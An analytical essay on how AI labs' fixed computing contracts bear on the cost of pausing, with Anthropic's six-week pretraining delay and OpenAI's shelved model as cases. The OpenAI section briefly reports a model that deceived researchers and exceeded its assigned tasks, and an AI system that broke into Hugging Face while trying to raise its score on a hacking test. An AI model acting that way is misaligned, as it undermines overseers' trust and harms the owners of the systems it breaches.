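A lab that slows down still has to pay for the chips it has ordered. It can slow down by starting to train a model later, holding back a finished model, or selling less of the models it already offers. Fixed computing bills seem to discourage a short training delay only weakly, and a long drop in sales much more.

### Training later, releasing later and selling less

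Suppose a lab's contract requires it to pay at least $100 million a month for chips. It uses $30 million worth to serve customers and the rest for research and training, which is close to Anthropic's split in the first half of 2026. If the lab postpones a training run that would have used $20 million worth, it saves nothing, because it still owes the full $100 million. But it can use those chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or test its models' safety.

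In a shortage, the delay could even raise the lab's income for a while. Anthropic took in about $6.80 for each dollar of computing it used to serve customers in that half-year. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, some of which it might not have needed if it had trained less.

A lab that holds back a finished model has already paid for the training, and its chips keep serving older models. It loses the extra sales the new model would have brought, and may lose some customers to a rival.

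A lab that sells less loses revenue immediately. Fried reported that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Cutting them all off would cost Anthropic about $4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. It could sell the freed capacity to other customers if any were waiting. Otherwise its income would fall while its computing bill stayed the same.

The minimum payment adds little to what Anthropic loses when it gives up a sale. If Anthropic paid only for the computing it used, giving up $1 of direct sales would save it about 15 cents in computing, and it would lose the other 85 cents, its margin on the sale. When it has to pay for the chips regardless, it loses the full dollar. The greater danger of a fixed bill is that a lab whose sales fall for long enough may be unable to pay it.

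### When freed chips find no buyers

Customer demand can fill the chips freed by postponing one training run much more easily than those freed by a general halt. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at least 2.7 times as much computing for research and other purposes as for serving customers. If it had stopped all of that work, customers would have had to use nearly four times as many tokens as they did then to keep the chips busy.

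Demand can also weaken for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies' growing shock at their AI bills, which Sam Altman called "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Parekh reported that Anthropic returned some computing capacity in November, when it was also delaying a training run. The two may be unrelated, but a lab turning customers away would probably have kept the capacity.

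A lab can also lose customers if its model is late, and most of Anthropic's customers can leave with little notice. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several Claude Opus models and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions seasonal effects, and Astra can't explain much of the quarter because it came out only in September. Still, a training delay that has no immediate financial effect could reduce sales the following year, when the lab has to pay for chips it ordered expecting a better model.

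### Anthropic's fixed bills as yearly sums

The table spreads Anthropic's minimum commitments evenly over each contract's term, counting from mid-2026 for Google and Microsoft. For SpaceX, it uses the roughly $3.1 billion a month that Zinner expects once all the capacity arrives in December.

| Supplier | Commitment | Assumed period | Rough yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 10 years | $11.0 billion |
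| Google | $121.3 billion | 7 years | $17.3 billion |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | 7 years | $6.7 billion |
| SpaceX | $3.1 billion a month | Full year, no cancellation | $37.2 billion |
| Total | | | $72.2 billion |

The total, which excludes Broadcom's leases and the smaller suppliers, is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. But Anthropic expects to pay all its suppliers only $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, so its actual payments must start lower than they would under an even schedule.

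Anthropic could easily afford a short pause. Six weeks of the bills in the table come to $8.3 billion. Mowshowitz counted about $131 billion on hand in October, and the November listing raised another $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Together, these sums would cover the bills in the table for almost three years without any revenue, assuming Anthropic had spent none of the money since and had no other costs.

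A long pause would be harder. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due by the end of 2030. After the first year, these payments average about $117 billion a year. If annual revenue stayed at $68 billion, it would fall $49 billion a year short of the payments, before salaries and other costs. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, Kahn reports.

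Anthropic could avoid paying part of this bill. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in early November covered arrangements that allow termination or take effect only if certain conditions are met. The SpaceX contracts make up about half of the rough yearly bill in the table. If Anthropic gave 90 days' notice as soon as it could, its payments to SpaceX would end around April and June 2027.

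### Funding that depends on growth

The money that Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic but not yet paid, up to $25 billion, depends on targets for its revenue and computing capacity. A pause that reduced sales or delayed the use of new chips could therefore postpone that funding just when Anthropic was earning less.

Google's revenue target covers twelve months, so a short pause would have less effect. If Anthropic sold nothing for six weeks, its yearly revenue would fall by only about 12%. Its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, and that would almost double within a year if quarterly sales stayed level. However, the targets are secret and might rise faster than that.

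Anthropic can wait for this money, but the same terms would put far more pressure on a lab with little cash. OpenAI may be more exposed because up to $35 billion of Amazon's investment in it is conditional.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

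Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model gives an estimated median setback to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic's next model may arrive weeks late while its researchers can keep improving their methods.

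Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into better models. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

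Comparing a repeated wait with a single training delay favours the wait. But the wait should also cost Anthropic less under its computing contracts, because it can keep using its chips for research with older models and sell the new model to customers. Pausing model launches, which Lotz says Anthropic has also done, is more likely to cost it sales. Anthropic's fixed computing bills therefore give it little reason to avoid the wait, which slows AI progress more in these forecasts.

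Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. In response to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use the chips to refine those models, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought an insider would expose a fake pause. An account of how Anthropic used its chips between November and January would help to settle the question. If Anthropic had always planned to use them for other work, we can learn little from the delay about whether contracts discourage costly pauses.

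Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to ABC News. That added about $28 billion to the value of Amazon's stake, more than Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon over two and a half years. Other news may have moved the price.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to launch it in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

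OpenAI's computing bills are larger than Anthropic's relative to its revenue, since the Oracle contract alone could average $60 billion a year. Those bills didn't force OpenAI to release the model. But OpenAI had other new products to sell and run on its chips, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, only a week before. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions, which business customers would have disliked too.

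OpenAI had also paused training that summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, forced the pause. An AI system had broken in while trying to score higher on a hacking test. The pause shows that a lab can stop training despite its contracts, but not that it would do so without an emergency.

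None of these delays required a lab to sell less of what it already offered, which is where fixed bills should matter most.

### Slowing down without rivals

In November, Anthropic went slightly further than its October prospectus had suggested. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The prospectus also describes using AI to build better AI as central to Anthropic's business, and warns that the company would lose to rivals if it failed at this. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced a delay that no rival had agreed to match.

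His position on longer pauses hasn't changed much. He still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic had said a pause would need the leading labs to take part and prove they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the statement was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

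Lab employees also put most of the blame on competition. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress and doesn't mention computing contracts. But competition and contracts reinforce each other, because a lab that loses customers to a rival still has to pay for the chips that served them. An agreement among labs would reduce the risk of losing customers, but each lab would still have to pay its suppliers.

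### Could a contract allow for a pause?

A supplier could let a lab postpone its minimum payments. Based on rough yearly totals, six weeks of bills from Amazon, Google and Microsoft come to about $4 billion. If the suppliers' cost of capital is 10% a year, a one-year delay would cost them about $400 million, which they could charge to the lab.

Broadcom already offers something similar by accepting notes at 9% interest in place of rent. Six weeks of that rent is about $2.9 billion, so deferring it for a year would cost Anthropic about $260 million in interest. Broadcom agreed to this to finance equipment, but it could also help Anthropic through a pause.

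A contract could instead let the lab rent its unused chips to someone else. That would reduce the lab's losses but might defeat the purpose of the pause, because the new user could be a rival training a more capable model. The lab could restrict buyers to work such as weather forecasting or serving existing models, but it would then have fewer buyers and need a way to check how they used the chips. Published accounts of Anthropic's contracts don't show whether it may resell its capacity.

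A safety exemption would cancel the lab's payments during a pause. The break-even formula for chip rents gives a rough estimate of how much this would add to the rent. The owner of the example chip breaks even at $1.60 an hour if someone rents it all year. If the lab could stop paying for six weeks every year and the chip stood idle, the owner would have to charge $1.81, or 13% more. With one six-week pause every five years, the increase would be only about 2%. Lenders might also charge the owner more, since they prefer contracts that guarantee payment.

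Deciding what counts as a safety pause is harder. A lab with too few customers could claim to be worried about its next model and stop paying. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. A contract could require an independent evaluator to confirm the reason for a pause, or apply only when a government orders one. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training and releases, which would provide a clear trigger. Many commercial contracts already excuse a party when a government prevents it from meeting its obligations, but they often still require payment.

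No lab or cloud provider has announced a contract with a safety exemption. Zinner reports that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon are subject to adjustments and exceptions, but he doesn't describe any that cover a voluntary pause. Anthropic's legal duty to weigh humanity's interests gives its directors some room to accept a costly delay, but it doesn't reduce what the company owes Amazon.

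The closest thing to a right to pause is the 90-day exit from the SpaceX contracts, but Anthropic would have no guarantee of getting the chips back. The parts of the contracts that Anthropic blacked out could contain an exemption, but that seems unlikely because Anthropic would have had good reason to tell investors about a clause that reduced one of its largest financial risks.
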